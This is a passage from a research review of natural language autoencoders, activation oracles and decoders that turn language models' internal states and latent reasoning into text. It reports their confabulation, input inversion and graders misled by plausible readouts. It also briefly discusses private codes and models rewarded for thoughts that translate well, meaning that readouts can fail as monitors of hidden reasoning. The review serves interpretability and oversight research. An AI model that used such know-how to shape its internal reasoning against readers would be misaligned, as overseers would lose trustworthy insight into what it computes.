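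These results are encouraging because they suggest that a bias in Claude's descriptions won't persist if it doesn't help rebuild the state. The third experiment, in which Claude had to write descriptions that were related to the text but false, is less encouraging. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims in readouts for 1,000 new texts, giving partial credit.

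| | Normal descriptions | False descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructor's FVE on Claude's descriptions, after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Accurate claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Accurate claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

(The researchers call these claims "plausible" instead of accurate, because they could check them only against the text and not against the model's computation.)

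The two autoencoders ended up with almost the same FVE, although one made accurate claims roughly eleven times as often as the other, so the FVE alone could not have shown which was more accurate. Training made the badly started readouts slightly more accurate and the normal ones much less accurate.

Both autoencoders were tested on a passage about exercise equipment that broke off partway through the word "exercise". Both identified the subject and quoted the final "exer" correctly. The normal autoencoder described the text as marketing for rehabilitation exercise, which is partly right, while the other wrongly described it as being about a book. Nearly all the other details in both readouts were invented.

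The researchers offer two explanations for how false text can reconstruct a state so well. The first is that a few true words supply most of the information needed for the reconstruction. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly. In a side experiment, an autoencoder that kept only the last paragraph of the normal descriptions still reached an FVE of 0.67.

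In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no readout, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. A verbalizer that could copy out those 12 tokens would therefore get a respectable score without describing any reasoning. A variant that received 12 neighbouring states did some of this copying. Its readouts repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard design.

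The second explanation is that the false claims depend on the text. Claude's falsehoods about a textile workshop differ from those about a music library, and a reconstructor can learn which false claims go with which texts. Both explanations are probably partly right. The experiment with the last paragraph shows that the first can account for most of the score, but it doesn't rule out the second.

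In a quick follow-up run that the researcher doesn't fully trust, the verbalizer started out quoting the last 64 tokens of the text instead of describing anything. It learned to write loose imitations of the source, often with the right general subject but the wrong details, and also reached 0.67.

All these runs used one small, fairly old model and a small dataset. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 made accurate claims far more often, despite a lower FVE of 0.61, so the 7.6% is probably not typical of the best translators. But it is close to what Lek and colleagues found for Anthropic's own Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder, where the text supported only about 7% of claims.

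### What further training improves

During training, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for the Claude models and rose in the Qwen replication. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had some reason to expect it to fall, since true claims help the reconstructor more than false ones. In all three of Lek and colleagues' models, an index of unsupported claims and bad writing rose with the FVE (correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90).

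The groups used different models and judges, which may explain why one found a flat rate of false claims and the others an increase. But better reconstruction did not bring fewer false claims in any of the normally started runs. In Lek and colleagues' runs, most of the invention was already there after the warm start, since the share of unsupported claims rose by at most 11 percentage points during later training and ended at around 80%.

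Training does make the readouts more useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a reader could use them to recover information that the states should contain, and scores on all five tests rose with the FVE for three Claude models. Some of the gains were small, such as an increase from 83% to 86% on classifying texts. A language model with the full text would probably do well on all five, so the tests are useful for comparing autoencoders but don't show that the readouts contain privileged information. Comparing FVEs between target models can mislead, since the Opus 4.6 autoencoder had a lower FVE than the two for Haiku models but did best on four of the five tests.

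Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on all their tests improved sharply in the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Over the next 400, the reconstruction kept getting better, but some scores stalled and others fell, including one for how well the readouts revealed the period in which a book was written. This is probably because the period contributes little to the squared error, so the verbalizer gradually uses the space for something that contributes more. Developers would do better to use a range of such tests than the FVE to decide when to stop training.

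The book test also provides some of the better evidence in favor of autoencoders. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a book's period, a blogger's age or an essay writer's native language, after removing documents that gave the answer away. For nearly all of the 32 wordings of the question, Qwen did better with the readouts than with the text itself. The readouts must therefore contain more than a garbled copy of the text. But the clues were in the text, since the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone. The verbalizer may have learned to mention such things from the warm-start descriptions, which Claude Sonnet wrote.

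### Rewarding true claims

The obvious way to fix a reward that doesn't favor truth is to change it. Lek and colleagues' Flow-NLA, the version that trains the reconstructor to remove noise, produced a smaller share of unsupported claims without any fact-checking, though most claims were still unsupported. The share fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 78% to 61% for Gemma 3 12B, and from 81% to 73% for Apertus.

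Bazzani and Mossing reward accuracy directly. A judge, Claude Opus, receives the text and four continuations that the target model might write, and gives each readout a score s from 1 to 9. The verbalizer's reward becomes

−‖h − AR(z)‖² + β(s − 5)/4

with β set so that the judge accounts for about half of the variation in the reward. A specific claim that turns out to be right earns a lot, a wrong one costs a lot, and a vague one earns almost nothing.

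Even so, using the judge throughout training produced vague readouts. For a notice about a Korean language program offering Cornell gift cards, the ordinary autoencoder wrongly named UC Berkeley and Loyola. The one trained with the judge wrote "likely university setting involving students or program involvement," which is less likely to be wrong but not much use. Bazzani and Mossing got better results when they added the judge only for a final 50 steps, after 500 steps of normal training. The claims became substantially more accurate, and the text became only slightly vaguer.

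The one clear loss, and a worrying one, was in detecting concepts that the researchers had artificially inserted into the state. An inserted concept is in the state but not in the text, so a verbalizer that has learned to stick to the text may be less likely to mention it. The judge is also instructed to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state, so this training doesn't directly make those claims more reliable.

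A simpler reward has the same drawback. The developer who swapped the names in readouts also tried rewarding the verbalizer for each name, number or quotation that appeared word for word in the source text. Over 800 steps, the share of these details found in the source rose from 12% to 42% while the FVE barely changed, so false details are evidently not necessary for good reconstruction. But the surest way to earn this reward is to recover the prompt and quote it, which is input inversion. Lek and colleagues decided against using the source text in their reward partly because it would bias readouts away from what can be learned from the state alone.

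*Train the Model, Not the Reader* changes the target model instead. While the target trains, small linear classifiers try to read chosen facts from its states, and their errors count towards its loss:

L = L_language + w · L_classifiers

In the template experiments, this made the chosen facts fully readable, and new autoencoders trained on these models reported them almost perfectly, with no codes. With Pythia-160M, a small model pretrained on ordinary text, 44% of the words the verbalizer reported were in the text, compared with 6% without the method. A simple probe did better than the verbalizer, so the paper recommends using it to check the verbalizer's output.

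The method requires someone to choose the facts in advance and to keep training for them, since they fade within a few hundred steps of other training. It also makes a fact readable without making the model use it. Patching the relevant states hardly changed the model's behavior.

All the rewards for accuracy require something to check the readout against, and a judge checking a continuous thought has little to use besides the question. In Carmen's puzzle problem, a judge would give the same credit to a readout containing "8 × 5 = 40" whether or not the model had done that multiplication.

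## Tests on arithmetic solved without written steps

Math problems that a model has to answer at once give a judge more to check. The model must work out the answer in its internal states, and a wrong answer narrows down the steps that could have produced it. Hu and Greenblatt (2026), in *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, used such problems to test whether translators can recover the steps. They concluded that the open autoencoders can do so "possibly, but definitely not reliably". The states they tested were ordinary ones, from models that usually reason in words but could not write any here.

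### The problems and the grades

The dataset has 907 mostly easy competition problems. About 600 come from contests for US middle-school students, and most of the rest from Hungarian high-school contests. Each prompt shows the target model ten of these problems with only their answers, states a new problem five times (which improves accuracy a little) and asks for an immediate answer. Hu and Greenblatt tested the autoencoders that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, as well as an Activation Oracle for Qwen3 8B.

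The autoencoders read the target model's state at the last position before the answer, about two-thirds of the way up its layers. The researchers tried blocking this position from using most of what the model had computed between the problem and that point, and it made little difference. Most of the relevant reasoning therefore seems to happen at the last position, which suggests it was a good place to read.

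The autoencoder's layer may be slightly too low. Simple probes predicted the first token of Gemma's answer about 80% of the time from the top layer, but at the autoencoder's layer they did no better than always guessing "1", which was right 35% of the time. The probes had little training data, but Gemma may also not have computed an answer by that layer, in which case even a perfect readout couldn't contain one.

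Claude Opus 4.7 graded every readout on seven points: the target's output, the correct answer, the problem, the method, the intermediate values, whether the reasoning led coherently to the output, and any mistake that would explain a wrong output. There were five possible grades for each:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing relevant |
| Spurious | Something that is clearly just noise |
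| Ambiguous | Possibly relevant, but only on a generous reading |
| Lax | Reasonably clear, with some noise |
| Strict | Clear, with no noise |

Five copies of Opus graded each readout, and the researchers used the median.

Most of the problems were too hard for the targets. Gemma got 15% right and Llama 18%. Because there is no reasoning to report when a model is just guessing, Hu and Greenblatt concentrate on the 123 easiest problems. Claude Opus 4.5 estimated that a typical entrant in the AIME, a selective US high-school contest, could solve each of these within a minute. Gemma and Llama each got 45 of them right.

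### Hints of a method, but rarely a chain

The results on the 123 easiest problems were as follows:

| What the readout does | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the target's output | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| Singles out that output | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least hints at reasoning that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
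| Looks like a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

The readouts for Qwen2.5 were much worse. Even for Gemma and Llama, the third row overstates how good the readouts are, because a readout often mentions several methods and numbers, most of them irrelevant, and a grader who knows the problem can pick out the ones that fit. When the model answered correctly, only about one in six of the readouts from before the answer contained anything like a line of reasoning.

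One of the best came from a problem that asked for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The working is

(9 − (−5)) / (6 − (−1)) = 14/7 = 2

and Gemma answered 2. The readout describes a textbook solution and quotes the general formula, (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1). It ends with a list of values that might come next, which includes 2, 1.5, 2/1 and 14/7. When the researchers stated the problem only once and changed the example problems, the new readout again contained the formula, 14/7 and 2, this time with 2.8, 1.4 and a mention of a "quadratic curve". The same three elements also recurred in readouts from nearby layers.

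The 14 and the 7 in "14/7" very probably come from the coordinates, since a verbalizer that had recovered only the topic, slopes, and the answer, 2, could just as easily have written 4/2 or 6/3. Gemma may have done the subtractions, or the verbalizer may have recovered the coordinates from the state and subtracted them itself. The coordinates don't appear in the readout, and the readouts generally reproduce the problems poorly. Hu and Greenblatt take this as some evidence that the intermediate values were in the states, but they point out that a verbalizer may recover more of the problem than it writes down.

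It's also hard to tell whether Gemma used a method that appears in a readout. Gemma correctly answered that an octagon has 20 diagonals, and the readout contained both the answer and the formula n(n − 3)/2. But Gemma could have memorized the answer and recalled the formula alongside it. Hu and Greenblatt have weak evidence against this. The formula appeared consistently in readouts from layer 38 upwards and the answer only from layer 39, whereas a memorized answer might have appeared well before the formula.

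The readouts are more typical for a problem that asks how many 24-cent cans of tomato soup John can buy for a dollar. Since 100/24 is about 4.17, the answer is 4, and every target got it right. Gemma's readout has a dollar divided by 25 cents. Qwen2.5's has 24 ÷ 5 = 4 coins and then moves on to counting books. Llama's contains the correct quotient, 4.166666666666667, but also has 166 divided by 4, giving 41. An auditor would have no reason to prefer 4.17 to 41 without already knowing the problem.

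### Wrong answers

Wrong answers are the better test of whether a translator reads the target's own steps, and the readouts did very badly on them. Gemma gave 78 wrong answers to the easiest problems. Only 6% of these had a readout that hinted at a mistake that might explain the output, and none had a readout that identified one with reasonable confidence. On the full dataset, 2 of 763 wrong answers had a readout that did.

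Only one of the readouts before these 78 wrong answers looked like a chain of thought. The problem was to count the three-digit numbers whose digits are distinct primes in increasing order. The correct answer is 4, because there are four ways to choose three of the prime digits 2, 3, 5 and 7. Gemma answered 10, and its readout contained a reference to the number of ways to choose 3 from 5, which is 10. Gemma may therefore have counted one prime too many, although the readout doesn't show which digits it counted.

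One of the two confident cases involves the smallest n for which 2^n + 1 and 2^n − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma wrote 561. According to the readout, Gemma was looking for the smallest composite "pseudoprime", with "Carmichael properties". Carmichael numbers are composite numbers that pass a common test for primes, and the smallest is 561. This explains the output very well, and few people would have guessed it. But Claude Opus 4.7 easily guessed it from the problem and the wrong answer alone. When the researchers had Gemma invent readouts from the same two pieces of information, 3 in 10 mentioned Carmichael numbers. (Steering experiments on this case did not settle the matter.)

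Hu and Greenblatt had Opus guess the cause of Gemma's errors with and without the readouts. For 61% of the problems, three judges all agreed that the two guesses were definitely the same. In those cases, the mistake was either obvious without the readout or missing from it.

Predictability doesn't seem to account for the large gap between right and wrong answers in the table, although the targets' wrong answers are harder to predict. The researchers checked this by looking only at readouts on the full dataset that made Gemma's output reasonably clear. Of these, 90% of the readouts before right answers at least hinted at some intermediate reasoning, compared with about half of the 26 before wrong answers. A verbalizer that recovers the problem and the output, then fills in the steps between them, would produce the same pattern, because correct steps don't lead to a wrong answer. But Gemma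 also tended to fail on harder problems, where it may have done less reasoning that a readout could report.

An informal experiment on plain multiplication, using the same Qwen2.5 autoencoder, had a more encouraging result. Qwen writes its answers one digit at a time, so the researcher could read the state before each digit. For 7 × 24 = 168, the readouts contained a different multiplication each time:

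| Digit that Qwen was about to write | Multiplication in the readout |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 × 12 = 108 |
| 6 | 2 × 8 = 16 |
| 8 | 12 × 14 = 168 |

In each case, the product in the readout has the right digit in the right place. This held for 90.5% of the digits tested, compared with 15% when the researcher shuffled the readouts. On harder problems, Qwen wrote 137 wrong digits. The readout indicated the same wrong digit for 64% of them and the correct digit for only one.

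If the verbalizer had been recovering the problem and multiplying correctly, it would have pointed to the correct digit much more often. It started as a copy of Qwen, so it may have made the same mistakes, and some wrong digits followed earlier wrong digits already in the text. Still, this is fairly good evidence that the readouts depend on the digit Qwen was about to write. It isn't evidence that they describe how Qwen multiplies. The verbalizer seems to have invented the calculations around that digit, since 9 × 12 is not a step in working out 7 × 24, and the products in the readouts were often wrong for the numbers given.

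### Rebuilding the state from an invented description

An autoencoder's reconstruction score should in principle help separate real steps from invented ones. If the autoencoder could rebuild the state from a readout more accurately than is possible without knowing a particular step, the readout would have to contain information about that step. Hu and Greenblatt found that the open autoencoders don't reconstruct states accurately enough for this argument to work.

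On the competition problems, the reconstructions from Qwen2.5's readouts had a negative FVE, meaning they were less accurate than guessing the average state. This can happen even when an autoencoder does well on ordinary text, because the states at the last positions of similar math prompts vary much less than the states in ordinary text. For example, if guessing the average gave an error of 0.1, a reconstruction error of 0.15 would give an FVE of 1 − 0.15/0.1 = −0.5.

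In another test, the researchers varied only the price of a can of soup, which changes how many cans John can buy. This time the average state was a better guess than the reconstruction for all three autoencoders. Gemma's reconstructions reflected some of the differences between prices, Llama's reflected them slightly, and Qwen2.5's hardly reflected them. A readout of arithmetic would need to get such details right.

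In a more direct test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received ten example readouts and invented new ones from the problem statements, without access to the states. A single invented readout usually rebuilt the state less accurately than the real one, but the best of ten was as accurate.

The real readouts therefore contain something that a typical invention lacks, though perhaps not much. Picking the best of ten inventions requires the true state, but the choice can convey at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of information about it. Hu and Greenblatt would want a real readout to beat the best of a very large number of inventions before treating its score as evidence of hidden reasoning. The result is weak evidence against a private code, since Sonnet's ordinary English worked about as well.

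### The oracle's solutions

The oracle's readouts looked better than the autoencoders', but there was more reason to doubt them. Hu and Greenblatt had Qwen3 fill its reasoning space with a row of x's before answering, then gave the oracle the states from the x's up to the last token before the answer. The question "What is the model computing? Show each step." worked best by far, and small changes to its wording made the results much worse.

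One problem asks how many ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The oracle described dividing eight people into four couples and gave the calculation

8! / (2⁴ × 4!) = 105

which is correct and matches Qwen3's answer. Apart from turning tentacles into people, this looks like an excellent readout.

The researchers then gave the oracle the states from the problem text as well. It reliably wrote good solutions with the right answer, but it seemed to do so just as often when Qwen3 got the problem badly wrong. A faithful account of Qwen3's reasoning would have reproduced at least some of its errors. The autoencoders also found almost no reasoning at those positions. The most likely explanation is input inversion, in which the oracle recovers the problem and solves it itself.

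Leaving out the problem text made it harder for the oracle to invent solutions but did not prevent it from doing so. In one problem, a school wants to divide 128 students into the smallest number of teams with at most eight students each. Qwen3 correctly answered 16, but the oracle described it as solving a different problem, in which 32 people are divided into groups of eight. The readout correctly calculates 8 × 4 = 32, then 32 ÷ 8 = 4, and concludes that there are four groups.

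That readout ends with the wrong answer, so someone comparing it with Qwen3's output could catch the error. But on the soup problem, the oracle described working out how many quarters are in a dollar. That calculation, 100 ÷ 25, also gives 4, so comparing the answers would not have caught the mistake.

The oracle that Jakkli and colleagues tested on arithmetic had almost the opposite problem. It kept giving stock answers such as 10 and 12, even when it had the states from the whole prompt. Jakkli and colleagues didn't check whether it also gave the correct number a high probability. The target models and questions were different, but the two results suggest that whether an oracle solves a problem or gives stock numbers can depend on details that have little to do with the target's reasoning.

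### When the graders were fooled

The graders, five copies of Opus, gave the top grade for coherence to the readout about 32 people. Reasoning before grading was optional, and none of the five did it for this readout. All five skipped it on about 15% of the oracle's problems, compared with 2–3% for the Gemma and Llama autoencoders. Copies that skipped the reasoning tended to grade too generously, so the oracle's grades are probably inflated relative to the autoencoders'.

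The graders also agreed much more on some points than on others. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.985 on whether a readout contained the target's output, which takes little more than searching for a number. It was 0.71 on coherence, 0.59 on intermediate values and 0.52 on mistakes. Taking the median of five grades reduces random errors, but not a bias that all five share.

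Hu and Greenblatt looked for such a bias by regrading the readouts for wrong answers, this time telling the graders that the target had answered correctly. The text was the same, so this should not have affected whether a readout pointed to the correct answer, but on five problems the grade rose from ambiguous to lax. One of these readouts repeatedly mentions 11, the correct answer, although the target wrote 19. The graders had apparently been reluctant to accept a clear prediction that didn't match the output. The bias affected few problems, so it can't explain much of the gap between right and wrong answers.

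The human grades were imperfect too. Hu and Greenblatt developed the grading prompts by comparing the results with hand grades for a few dozen readouts. When the human grader reviewed the disagreements, they moved at least partway towards Opus's grade in about two-thirds of cases. Hu and Greenblatt suggest putting more weight on differences between autoencoders than on the absolute scores, which seems right. The low scores for explaining mistakes are probably still reliable, though, because the graders' known errors were mostly on the generous side.

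### Weak models, a correctable bias and more training

Qwen2.5's reconstructions were poor even on problems it could solve. It got 39 of the 123 easiest problems right, and on those 39 the reconstruction beat the average state only 10 times. The difficulty of the problems, which one commenter on the study suggested as the cause, can therefore be only part of the explanation.

The commenter also asked whether the reconstructions were all off in the same direction, and to a large extent they were. The correction is simple. If ĥ is a reconstructed state and h is a real one, both scaled to length 1, the corrected guess is

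ĥ′ = ĥ − mean(ĥ) + mean(h)

rescaled to length 1, with both means taken over the set of problems. After this correction, more than three-quarters of Qwen2.5's reconstructions on the easiest problems beat the average state. So its readouts contain more information about the individual problems than the raw score suggested. But the correction changes only the reconstruction, and the readouts themselves are just as hard to interpret as before.

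Hu and Greenblatt think more training could fix the problem, perhaps with autoencoders that read several layers or positions, and with a paraphrasing step to block private codes. So far, the evidence that a better reconstruction score brings better readouts is mixed. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* more than doubled the FVE of an autoencoder for Qwen3.6-27B, from 0.185 to 0.413. But when language-model judges compared readouts from before and after, they preferred the later ones only 54.5% of the time, which is within the margin of error of 50%.

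Bazzani and Mossing ran a test similar to Hu and Greenblatt's on a larger scale. Qwen3-8B had to answer 4,913 problems from the MATH benchmark with just a number, and their autoencoder produced five readouts for each problem from the model's state just before the answer. A problem counted as a success if at least one of the five readouts contained a plausible description of how Qwen3 had solved it, such as a reference to Vieta's formulas, which relate an equation's coefficients to its solutions. The success rate rose early in reinforcement learning and then fell, as their score for a book's period had, even though the reconstruction kept improving.

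This test is easier to pass than Hu and Greenblatt's because the judge requires only a plausible method, and a verbalizer that had recovered the problem could often supply one. MATH is also an old benchmark, and many models have memorized some of its answers. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answers 80% to 90% of MATH problems without written steps, regardless of difficulty. Qwen3 may also have memorized some answers, and for those problems there would be no calculation to find.

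Nobody seems to have published a version of the test on a frontier model, which should have more reasoning to read. On Hu and Greenblatt's dataset, with each problem stated five times, Claude Opus 4.5 gets about half the answers right, around three times as many as Gemma. The test could already be run on Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller step up from Gemma, because ceselder released an autoencoder for it in *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*. The autoencoder's FVE rose from 0.53 to about 0.78 during reinforcement learning.

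A more capable model's reasoning won't necessarily be easier to translate. Redwood Research warns that models that do a lot of reasoning without writing it down may come to think less like humans, and a judge looking for a familiar method could then give an accurate translation a low score.

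## What has been read from continuous thoughts and recurrent states

Several research groups have trained translators on latent reasoning. Most treat a written solution to the problem as the correct readout, since they have no other description of the reasoning. But a translator could produce a matching readout by solving the problem itself instead of translating the state. Methods that use no trained translator are a useful check. Vocabulary projection, for example, can't do arithmetic, so it can't solve an arithmetic problem itself.

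### Decoders trained on written solutions

Heima, which Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Efficient Reasoning with Hidden Thinking*, is a model that answers questions about images. In its training data, each written solution has stages, such as a summary of the task, a caption for the image and the reasoning. The researchers replace one stage after another with a single special token, until the model produces only these "thinking tokens" and an answer. A separate translator for each stage, which they call a decoder, turns the token back into text. The decoder receives the question and the top-layer state at the thinking token, but not the image. Its training maximizes

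log P(written stage | question, prompt, state)

In one example, a user asks which brand a car belongs to and what badges indicate it. The caption decoder describes a sleek black sports car with a logo that "resembles a cross with a circle", and the reasoning decoder identifies the badge as BMW's. Shen, Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the states contain visual information. They are probably right, because the question mentions a car and badges but no color or brand. But "BMW" is also the answer, so the state could contain it even if the model never went through the steps in the readout. Much of the other text, such as the remark that the badge on the grille is crucial, would fit almost any question about a car's brand. Training a second decoder on the same questions without the states would show how much the states contribute.

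Another problem is that even a perfect readout would describe a state that the later reasoning doesn't directly use. It would describe the top layer's output, which is used only to predict the next token and isn't available to later positions. Those positions take in the thinking token, which is the same for every question at a given stage, and can draw on the lower layers' states. The lower layers probably contain much of the same information, so this may not matter much in practice.

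Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, withhold the question from the decoder. Their model reasons in a short sequence of codes from a list of 10,000. To create the codes, they turn each written solution into an image, compress the image with a text-recognition model, and replace each resulting vector with the nearest one on the list. The language model learns to produce the codes and then the answer. Meanwhile, a decoder learns to rebuild the written solution y from the codes z alone, by minimizing

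L = −Σ log P(y_t | earlier words of y, z)

In one of their problems, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week. The written solution multiplies 3 by 3 to get 9 sprints, then 9 by 60 to get 540 meters. The readout instead multiplies 3 by 60 to get 180, then 180 by 3 to get 540. In another problem, about Eliza's overtime pay, the readout has the name Ethan instead of Eliza and the phrase "extra comic pays", but the amounts, 400 and 60, are correct.

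The wrong name suggests that the decoder did not recover the question and solve it, since it would then probably have got the name right too. The different route to 540 also suggests that the decoder isn't reciting the written solution. Chang and colleagues call the errors in names and units inconsequential, which is fair for the arithmetic. But the readout for James also has him running "180 miles in a sprint", when 180 is the number of meters he runs in a day. Someone with only the readout could not tell which of its details came from the codes.

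These codes are also unusually easy to translate because they began as compressed copies of written solutions. Decoding them is more like expanding shorthand than interpreting an unfamiliar representation. Qwen3-4B was also less accurate when using them, scoring 62.2% on GSM8K with about 6.5 codes per problem, compared with 83.1% when it wrote out about 120 tokens of reasoning.

In the last stage of training, the reward depends partly on the readout. Another language model gets the question and the decoded text, and the reasoning model gets a bonus if that second model reaches the correct answer. The reasoning model gets this bonus even if its own answer is wrong and disagrees with the readout, so this training could easily make readouts more correct without making them more faithful.

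### When the readout is better than the answer

FLaRe, a system presented in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026), gives some idea of how much a decoder can add. It compresses each written solution into eight vectors of 512 numbers each. A model learns to produce such vectors from a question by refining random noise over 20 steps, and then to answer from the vectors. The decoder that learned to rebuild the written solutions can also turn the model's vectors into a written solution with its own answer.

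In one version, the model answered 50.7% of GSM8K problems correctly, and the decoded solutions gave the right answer to 61.3%. So for at least a tenth of the problems, the decoded solution had the right answer and the model gave a wrong one. An auditor reading those solutions would find nothing to explain the model's mistakes.

Ouali and colleagues think the vectors often encode a good solution that the model then fails to use. But they also point out that the decoder writes one token at a time and can turn a slightly wrong vector into a well-formed solution. Other versions of the system provide some evidence of how much the decoder repairs. A decoder that wrote equations from the vectors alone beat the model's own answers by 7.0 points, and one that also had the question and wrote in ordinary language beat them by 13.5 points. One would expect the larger lead if the decoder was solving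 part of the problem. But a decoder with three times as many parameters had about the same lead as a smaller one, roughly 6 points. If the lead came mostly from the decoder, the larger one should have had a bigger lead.

Ouali and colleagues also compared 66 versions of the compression. A version's accuracy in rebuilding real written solutions was almost unrelated to how often the model's own vectors decoded to a right answer (correlation −0.12). A decoder's score on written solutions is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do on the thoughts a model produces itself.

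Two other recent systems train the thoughts themselves to support a written explanation. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) uses one loss for the answer and another for the written reasoning, and computes both from the same latent thoughts. In *CoLT* (2026), each thought has to encode its own stretch of the written solution. For example, if a solution has 60 tokens and the model uses three thoughts, each thought encodes 20 tokens.

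This kind of training makes a readout's content more likely to be encoded in the thoughts. It doesn't ensure that the model uses that content, because a state can hold both a copy of the explanation and a different calculation that produces the answer.

### An oracle for CODI

A developer's small experiment, in iter.ca's *Latent reasoning oracles research notes*, comes closest to an Activation Oracle for continuous thoughts. The target was a CODI model built on Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. The developer could not find a good source of labels and tried three training tasks:

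1. Predict how removing a step of latent reasoning affects the final answer.
2. Predict the final answer from the thoughts before the model has finished.
3. Given the thoughts and the answer, work out the prompt.

The resulting readouts were "mostly coherent but wrong". When asked what the model was thinking about, the oracle output "72", the answer to the problem. The developer attributes this to the training tasks, which all involved the final answer, so the oracle got very good at predicting it and learned little about the steps. This explanation seems likely, and the third task also directly trains the oracle in input inversion.

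It's not clear how the oracle got 72. If this CODI model, like the one Cywinski and colleagues studied, had no readable final answer in its latent states, the oracle either found the answer in a form that projection misses or computed the last step itself. The experiment is small and unpolished, so its failure is weak evidence about what a well-trained oracle could do.

iter.ca also makes an argument in favor of latent reasoning. A model that writes out its reasoning can choose to write something misleading, but it probably has less control over how an oracle will interpret its latent thoughts. This may be true as long as the oracle plays no part in training the model. Once its readouts affect the reward, as they do in Chang and colleagues' system, the model has an incentive to produce thoughts that translate well.

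### Does the model need the states at all?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe used only vocabulary projection, without trained translators. They studied Coconut and CODI versions of two small models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, with six latent states for each problem. Their early-stopping test also measured how many of these states the models needed.

On two sets of logic puzzles, the latent models' answers settled after 0% to 4% of their latent states on average, while the answers of models that reasoned in words settled after 47% to 98% of their written steps. On GSM8k, the latent models' answers settled after 23% to 69% of their states, depending on the model.

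The puzzles may not require much reasoning. In one of the two sets, the model is supposed to follow a chain of made-up categories to decide, for instance, whether Max is wooden. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that every puzzle in the set can be solved by always moving to the category that leads to the most other categories. A model could learn this rule by counting how often each word appears. A translator trained on the written solutions would still produce the whole chain from Max to the conclusion, and every step would be true.

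They also trained models that could answer directly, reason in words, or use latent states, all with the same weights. On the puzzles, the models were almost equally accurate with latent reasoning and with direct answers. On GSM8k, latent reasoning changed Coconut's accuracy by less than a point compared with answering directly. It raised CODI's accuracy by 5.9 points on GPT-2 and lowered it by 2.4 on Llama, though Cywinski and colleagues, who introduced this comparison, found a gain of 4.9 points for CODI on Llama. So even on math problems, much of these models' advantage over ones that answer directly seems to come from training on written solutions, and the latent states seem to add fairly little.

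### Searching for a known solution

For the math problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for correct written solutions among the ten tokens closest to each latent state. In Carmen's puzzle problem, for example, the last step of the solution is 30 + 40 = 70, and 70 is the model's answer. The search looks for 30 and 40 at earlier positions, and finds 40 at state 4 and 30 at state 1. It then looks for the numbers that produced them, and finds 5 and 8 at state 3, before the 40, and 10 and 3 at state 0, before the 30. All the numbers appear in a possible order, so the solution counts as found.

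Many problems have more than one valid solution, so the researchers searched for up to ten per problem. They also ran a more lenient search, in which numbers from the question didn't have to appear in the states.

| What the search looked for | All numbers must appear in the states | Numbers from the question are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| A correct solution, when Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly | 65% | 93% |
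| A correct solution, when one of the other three models answered correctly | 8–17% | 65–71% |
| A correct solution, when the model answered wrongly | – | 24–36% |
| Any of five solutions to unrelated problems | – | 2–8% |

Dilgren and Wiegreffe used the lenient search for their main result, that they could find correct solutions for 65% to 93% of correct answers. Three of the four models mostly keep the results of their steps in the latent states, but not the numbers that go into those steps. They have no need to copy those numbers, which they can look up in the question. A reader of these models' states would therefore typically find only part of the solution, such as 30 and then 40, and would have to work out from the question which numbers to multiply.

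The lenient search also succeeds easily on short problems. A two-step solution needs only one number to appear in the states, because the model's answer supplies the other result. On GPT-2, the success rate fell from 99% with two steps to 38% with five for Coconut, and from 85% to 20% for CODI. Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute this to the models' limited capacity for long solutions, though a longer solution is also harder to find because more numbers have to appear.

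The low rate for unrelated problems shows that ten tokens per state are not enough to match an arbitrary solution. A harder test would use wrong solutions built from the question's own numbers, since a model that reasons incorrectly or a careless reader would produce solutions like these.

### What the search reveals about mistakes and shortcuts

Projection can sometimes show why a model went wrong. In one problem, Bailey starts with some money, receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100. She must have started with $100 − $40 = $60, but Coconut answered 140. Its latent states projected to 40 and then to 140, so it had apparently added the allowance instead of subtracting it. Near the end, 60 was also among the closest tokens, but it ranked much lower.

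In Hu and Greenblatt's tests, by contrast, autoencoders almost never identified the mistake behind a wrong answer. The models and problems were different, so this doesn't prove projection is the better method. But a wrong number in a projection is good evidence of a wrong calculation in the model, because projection uses no knowledge of arithmetic that could bias its output toward the right number.

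A problem about crabs shows the opposite danger. Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer, and Rani has 10 more than Monic. The written solution finds 36 for Monic, adds 36 and 40 to get 76, finds 46 for Rani, and adds 76 and 46 to get 122. Coconut's states contained 36, 46 and 122 but not 76, so it seems to have added all three counts at once. The search counted this as a failure, although the reading was clear. A translator trained on written solutions would probably include 36 + 40 = 76, and graders comparing its readout with the written solution would mark that step correct even though the model seems to have skipped it.

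### Changing a number in the question

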